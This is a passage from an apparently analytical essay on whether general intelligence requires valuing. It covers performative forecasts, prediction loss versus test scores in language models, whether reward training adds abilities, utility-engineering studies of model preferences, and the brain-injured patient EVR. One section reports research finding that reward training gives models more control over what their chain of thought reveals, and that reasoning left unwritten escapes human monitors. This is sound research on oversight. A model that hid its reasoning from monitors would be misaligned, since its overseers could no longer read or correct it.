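Most performative forecasts still don't require a choice between outcomes. If a one-point rise in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than one point, exactly one forecast is self-consistent. For example, if the chance of a bank run is 24 per cent plus a fifth of the published forecast, only 30 per cent is right. A question has several self-consistent forecasts only if people react more strongly than this at some levels of the forecast, as they do in a panic. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses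 performative power, which measures how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A system that billions of people consulted could have far more of this power than a newspaper.

This problem would count against a predictor's general intelligence only if questions with several self-consistent answers made up a large share of what a well-educated adult can answer, and if the predictor had to choose among the answers itself. Neither condition is likely to hold. Publishing an answer doesn't change whether a proof is valid, what caused a past war or how a drug affects the liver, and an examiner can keep even a forecast about people private. If 20 questions in a test of 1,000 had several self-consistent answers, a predictor that refused to choose would lose at most 2 per cent of the marks. It could still explain what publishing each answer would cause, and a person could go further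 only by deciding which outcome they wanted. Such cases can matter for safety even if they are much rarer, because a single published forecast could bring down a bank.

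## Evidence on how far general ability comes apart from valuing

Language models and people with brain injuries provide evidence on different parts of the dispute. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it can show how much ability prediction produces on its own. If a model has also been trained by reward, its abilities can't be credited to prediction alone, but they can still show whether something has to be alive to reach a given level of competence. People whose injuries damaged their ability to value things but spared their memory and reasoning can show how far memory and reasoning depend on valuing in a human brain.

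### Competence without life

The strongest systems of 2026 were first pretrained to predict text and then trained by reward. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the reward training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, among other things. These systems' successes therefore don't show that prediction alone is enough for general intelligence.

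AI-written proofs bear on the claim that only living things can achieve such competence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, whose definitions differ only in some plus and minus signs. As the grid gets larger, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows moderately, and the proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows much faster.

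Nobody had found a proof, so no human text contained the relevant steps. If a model's sense of relevance were only borrowed from human writers, it should have failed here. The result also makes Froese's dilemma for enactivists harder to avoid. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that mathematics is a small world with fixed symbols and rules. Those rules settle whether a proof is correct, but they don't determine which of countless possible lemmas to try, and mathematicians had searched for more than forty years. The answer is stronger for tasks like looking after a child, about which the proofs provide no evidence. People also chose the conjecture, but competence of this kind doesn't seem to require a stake of one's own, unless the models have one that nobody has identified.

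### Prediction loss and test scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 31 base models, which are trained only to predict text, predicted new text with how well they did on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It measured prediction in bits per character, because a model with a lower log loss on a text can compress it into fewer bits. The texts were about 330 million characters of web pages, code and mathematics papers, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

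The correlation between bits per character and average test score was −0.93. A straight line accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in average score between the models, and its predictions are typically off by about three percentage points. For one multiple-choice exam, the models only had to predict text. Huang and colleagues gave each model only the question and counted the option with the highest probability as its answer.

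The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the test, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with predictions of ordinary web pages. A model's usefulness depends on what it has learned to predict, so whoever assembles the training text judges which features matter. The study also covered only fairly short texts and well-trained models. For code, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found that a logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line.

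OpenAI has since published similar measurements for its own models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. The measure is log-perplexity, the average log loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 37 to 47 per cent, which makes the true text of a 100-token passage about ten billion times as probable.

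Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Yet the models improved enormously during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but differ little in loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the prediction stage and from the shift to "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. (The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.)

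Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models improve for reasons other than better prediction, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. All had published parameters, so Ivanov could measure the loss of their base models. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models whose base models predicted equally well, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this type improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the improvement (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent) did not depend on better prediction. The 6.9 points include the effects of everything that changed over time apart from the base model's loss, including better training by reward and longer reasoning.

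Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable. These findings count against the claim that better prediction explains all recent progress. They don't show whether the later training creates abilities or only makes existing ones easier to use. Raschka takes the second view, writing that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

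### Does training by reward add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. The rewarded versions had learned from a simple rule: an answer earned 1 if an automatic check found it correct and 0 if not. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

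pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

The models trained with rewards did better on every set of problems when given one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its reward-trained version when each had 128 tries.

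A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After training by reward, it solves the first 80 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single try rises from 6 to 40 per cent. But given 256 tries at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

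Yue and colleagues also found that base models gave a fairly high probability to solutions written by models trained by reward, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current training by reward doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved problems it couldn't solve before. The small model learned from examples, as a predictor does, but the model that wrote them had learned by reward.

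The comparison is cleanest for mathematics, where the starting point was a true base model. In the coding and picture tests, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions. But most of the mathematics results came from the Qwen series, and Huang and colleagues had found signs that the pretraining data for earlier Qwen models included some test problems. Some of the base models' rare successes may therefore have come from memorization.

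A model can also reach a correct answer by luck. Some of the problems come from AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64 per cent chance of finding the right answer within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on seven of the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly. They left out one unclear case and found at least one sound solution for five of the other six.

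Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning much more widely. They counted a try as a success only if a second language model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. By this measure, a rewarded model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues had tested the same rewarded model and seen the base model overtake it. This is good evidence that lucky guesses inflated the base model's results. But the judge could have been biased towards the tidier reasoning that rewarded models tend to write.

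*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row and tracked them while the model was trained by reward. A substantial fraction became solvable, though the model gradually lost the ability to solve more and more of the problems it could solve before. Some of the apparent gains could be luck on the second measurement, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail all 256 tries 77 per cent of the time. Luck is a harder explanation to apply to a further experiment, in which training only on problems where all eight of the model's attempts had failed still raised its success over 256 tries above the base model's on difficult tests.

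*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that is consistent with both sides. If a model gets each step of a 50-step solution right 80 per cent of the time, it will get all 50 right about once in 70,000 tries. If training raises its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in 13. Training can therefore enable the model to solve a problem it would almost never have solved before, without teaching it a new skill for any step.

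Studies of the networks' internals also seem to conflict. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training by reward changes which outputs a model produces but largely preserves its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, linked to reasoning, that emerged during this training. Both can be right, because a network could keep its existing way of detecting errors while developing new features.

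A base model can often produce a correct solution but seldom does, so a pure predictor needs some way to pick that solution out. In the Scientist AI, the estimator would do this using only predictions. That works if one try in a hundred is correct, but it takes a great deal of computation if only one in 70,000 is. Training by reward may therefore be necessary in practice for the hardest problems, at least with current methods.

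Even so, these experiments rewarded the model for getting the right answer. The reward sets a standard for good answers, which is close to an epistemic standard, and the choice of problems reflects a judgement about what is worth solving. The reward also selects outputs because they pass a check, so the trained model is no longer strictly a predictor. The experiments don't show that the model needed a stake in the outcome, a moral outlook, or a preference about anything beyond passing the check.

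### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Much of the improvement from training by reward is in a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, so a test that forbids it shows more clearly what pretraining contributes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models predict text better, and that some changes to the design of the network also help. Training by reward instead increased models' control over what their chain of thought shows.

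draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same correlation and worries about its implications for safety, since people can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. For the dispute about values, the correlation suggests that learning to predict text builds some ability to reason, and not just a store of facts. To predict the last line of a calculation, for instance, it helps to have done the calculation.

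The evidence is indirect because the models that draganover compares had further training before they were tested. It is also getting harder to find a model that training with rewards hasn't influenced. Wang and colleagues studied the effects of training on text written by other models, and a base model trained on the output of rewarded models may inherit some of what those models learned from reward.

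### Do language models acquire preferences?

If prediction alone produced preferences, a pure predictor might be impossible in practice even though general ability didn't logically require preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a life. They then looked for a utility function, a single scale of value, that would account for the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

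Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models made choices that fitted such a scale better. They also had fewer circular preferences, like those in the earlier example of tea, coffee and cocoa. Three choices made by tossing coins would form a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices rarely did. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared by this method to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

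Most of the models were chat models, including GPT-4o and instruction-trained members of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Companies had already trained these models to answer in ways that people approved of, so the models' preferences could have come from that training. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether prediction alone produces preferences.

Critics also doubt that the preferences are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' stated cultural preferences varied greatly with the format of the question. Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none, because it must still name one option. Mazeika and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking each question in both orders. If a model always picks the first option, its choices average out to 50 per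 cent, which is counted as indifference. But this doesn't correct for other effects of wording, or show what a model would say if it could decline to choose.

Coherent answers could also come from predicting people well, since most people don't contradict themselves from one sentence to the next. A model that predicts them well should give consistent answers even if it has no preferences, and should become more consistent as its predictions improve. One could test this by telling a base model who is speaking. If it ranks a steak dinner high when the speaker is a butcher and low when the speaker is a vegetarian, the ranking reflects its prediction of the character. A preference of the model's own should persist across characters and influence what the model does when nobody asks about it.

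*Utility Engineering* gives a reason to check for such preferences, especially before letting a model act on its own. Mazeika and colleagues report that ability and the coherence of preferences increase together. This would also happen if ability produced coherent answers, so it doesn't show that the models are capable because they have preferences.

### Patient EVR

Critics of the pure predictor can point to people for whom losing emotion was a disaster. The best known is EVR, whom the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. The brain-injured patient Sutskever mentioned closely resembles him. EVR was 35, a successful accountant with a family, when surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead. The operation damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides of his brain.

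He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were intact. But he went into business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, lost a series of jobs and divorced twice. Small decisions could take hours. To choose a restaurant, he would compare menus, seating and atmosphere, and drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still might not decide.

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of social life. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward situations, to predict the consequences of an action, and to pick the most likely next picture in a cartoon of people interacting. He did at least as well as healthy people. He could predict what would happen in imaginary situations but failed to make sensible choices in his own life.

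Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. *Unconscious knowledge* describes it as a scientific version of the everyday idea of a gut feeling. When something good or bad happens, the body reacts, and the brain stores a link between the situation and the reaction. A similar situation later triggers the same type of feeling, sometimes without any change in the body, and the feeling steers the person towards or away from an option. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is supposed to store these links. Without these links, EVR could describe each restaurant, but none felt like the one to choose.

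### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game in 1994 to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. Players start with a $2,000 loan of play money and turn over 100 cards, choosing freely from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives each deck's net result and how often it brings a loss.

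| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew only from decks C and D would finish $2,500 ahead, and one who drew only from A and B $2,500 behind. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

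In 1997 Bechara and colleagues measured how much players' skin sweated just before they chose a card, and asked them every ten cards or so what they knew about the game. The ten healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from decks A and B, and to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The six patients never developed this sweating response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

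Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes the questionnaire they used instead. Players rated every deck, gave their reasons, and estimated its average net result, its average wins and losses, and the number of losses to expect in ten cards. Their answers showed that healthy players who were choosing well nearly always knew which decks were better. Their good choices could therefore be explained without assuming that bodily signals had guided them before they had this knowledge.

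Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured sweating in players of the Iowa Gambling Task and asked them after every ten choices what they knew about the decks. They found that players' choices improved once they knew about the decks, and that this improvement did not follow a difference in sweating between good and bad choices.

Damasio's group replied to Maia and McClelland that knowing about the decks doesn't rule out an influence from the body, and that the patients who knew the right answer still chose badly. That reply is fair, but it rests on three people. The patients' failure may also have a simpler cause. In the original game, the large losses in decks A and B come only after several profitable cards, so players first learn to like those decks and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the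 cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. The patients seem to have struggled with the original game at least partly because they had trouble unlearning a first impression.

The game is also a doubtful measure of good judgement, because healthy players in some studies like deck B, which loses money overall even though only one card in ten carries a loss.

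*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a recent review, rejects Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that the brain's evaluation of rewards and punishments must pass through the body before it can influence a decision. The review cites "rather overwhelming evidence" against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions, but it accepts that the brain evaluates rewards and punishments. A critic of the pure predictor could therefore give up somatic markers and still hold that people need to value things in order to decide.

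### Why both sides can cite these cases

EVR kept his measured intelligence and his ability to predict what people would do, so a defender of the pure predictor can treat him as evidence that understanding survives when valuing fails. A critic can reply that a man who spends an evening comparing restaurants has lost an important kind of intelligence. EVR behaved much like Dennett's robot R2D1, which kept considering facts when it should have acted.

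The disagreement is partly about the definition of intelligence. EVR would do badly on Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures success at achieving goals, but well on most of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. The cases support a narrower conclusion than either side usually draws. A person needs preferences over outcomes and a way to apply them to the decision in order to choose among options, but EVR apparently needed much less to estimate what each option would lead to. The three patients who kept using the bad decks after correctly identifying them showed the same separation.

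A pure predictor wouldn't have to face the kind of choices EVR did, but the scaffold around it could waste time as he did if its designers gave it no good rule for when to stop.

EVR's case is an imperfect test because he had valued things normally for 35 years before his operation. He learned what an insult or a bargain is while he could still feel anger and pleasure, and he may have kept that knowledge as someone who goes blind keeps a knowledge of colours. His case therefore can't show whether a system that had never valued anything could acquire the same understanding. He also hadn't stopped valuing things entirely, since he remarried after the operation and still wanted a good dinner.

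People who suffered prefrontal damage as infants are a closer comparison to a system without built-in value judgements. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. They had normal basic intellectual abilities but behaved badly, as people injured in adulthood often do. Unlike EVR, they also did poorly on tests of social and moral reasoning, and approached moral dilemmas largely in terms of avoiding punishment.

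This result gives some support to Putnam's claim that a person must have shared an ethical point of view to acquire concepts like cruelty. It also suggests that most of the abilities measured by intelligence tests can develop without normal valuation. But two people are a small sample, and their injuries may have disrupted learning from reward and punishment without stopping them from caring about either. They also had far less to learn from than a language model, which can be trained on millions of descriptions of how people feel about cruel acts.
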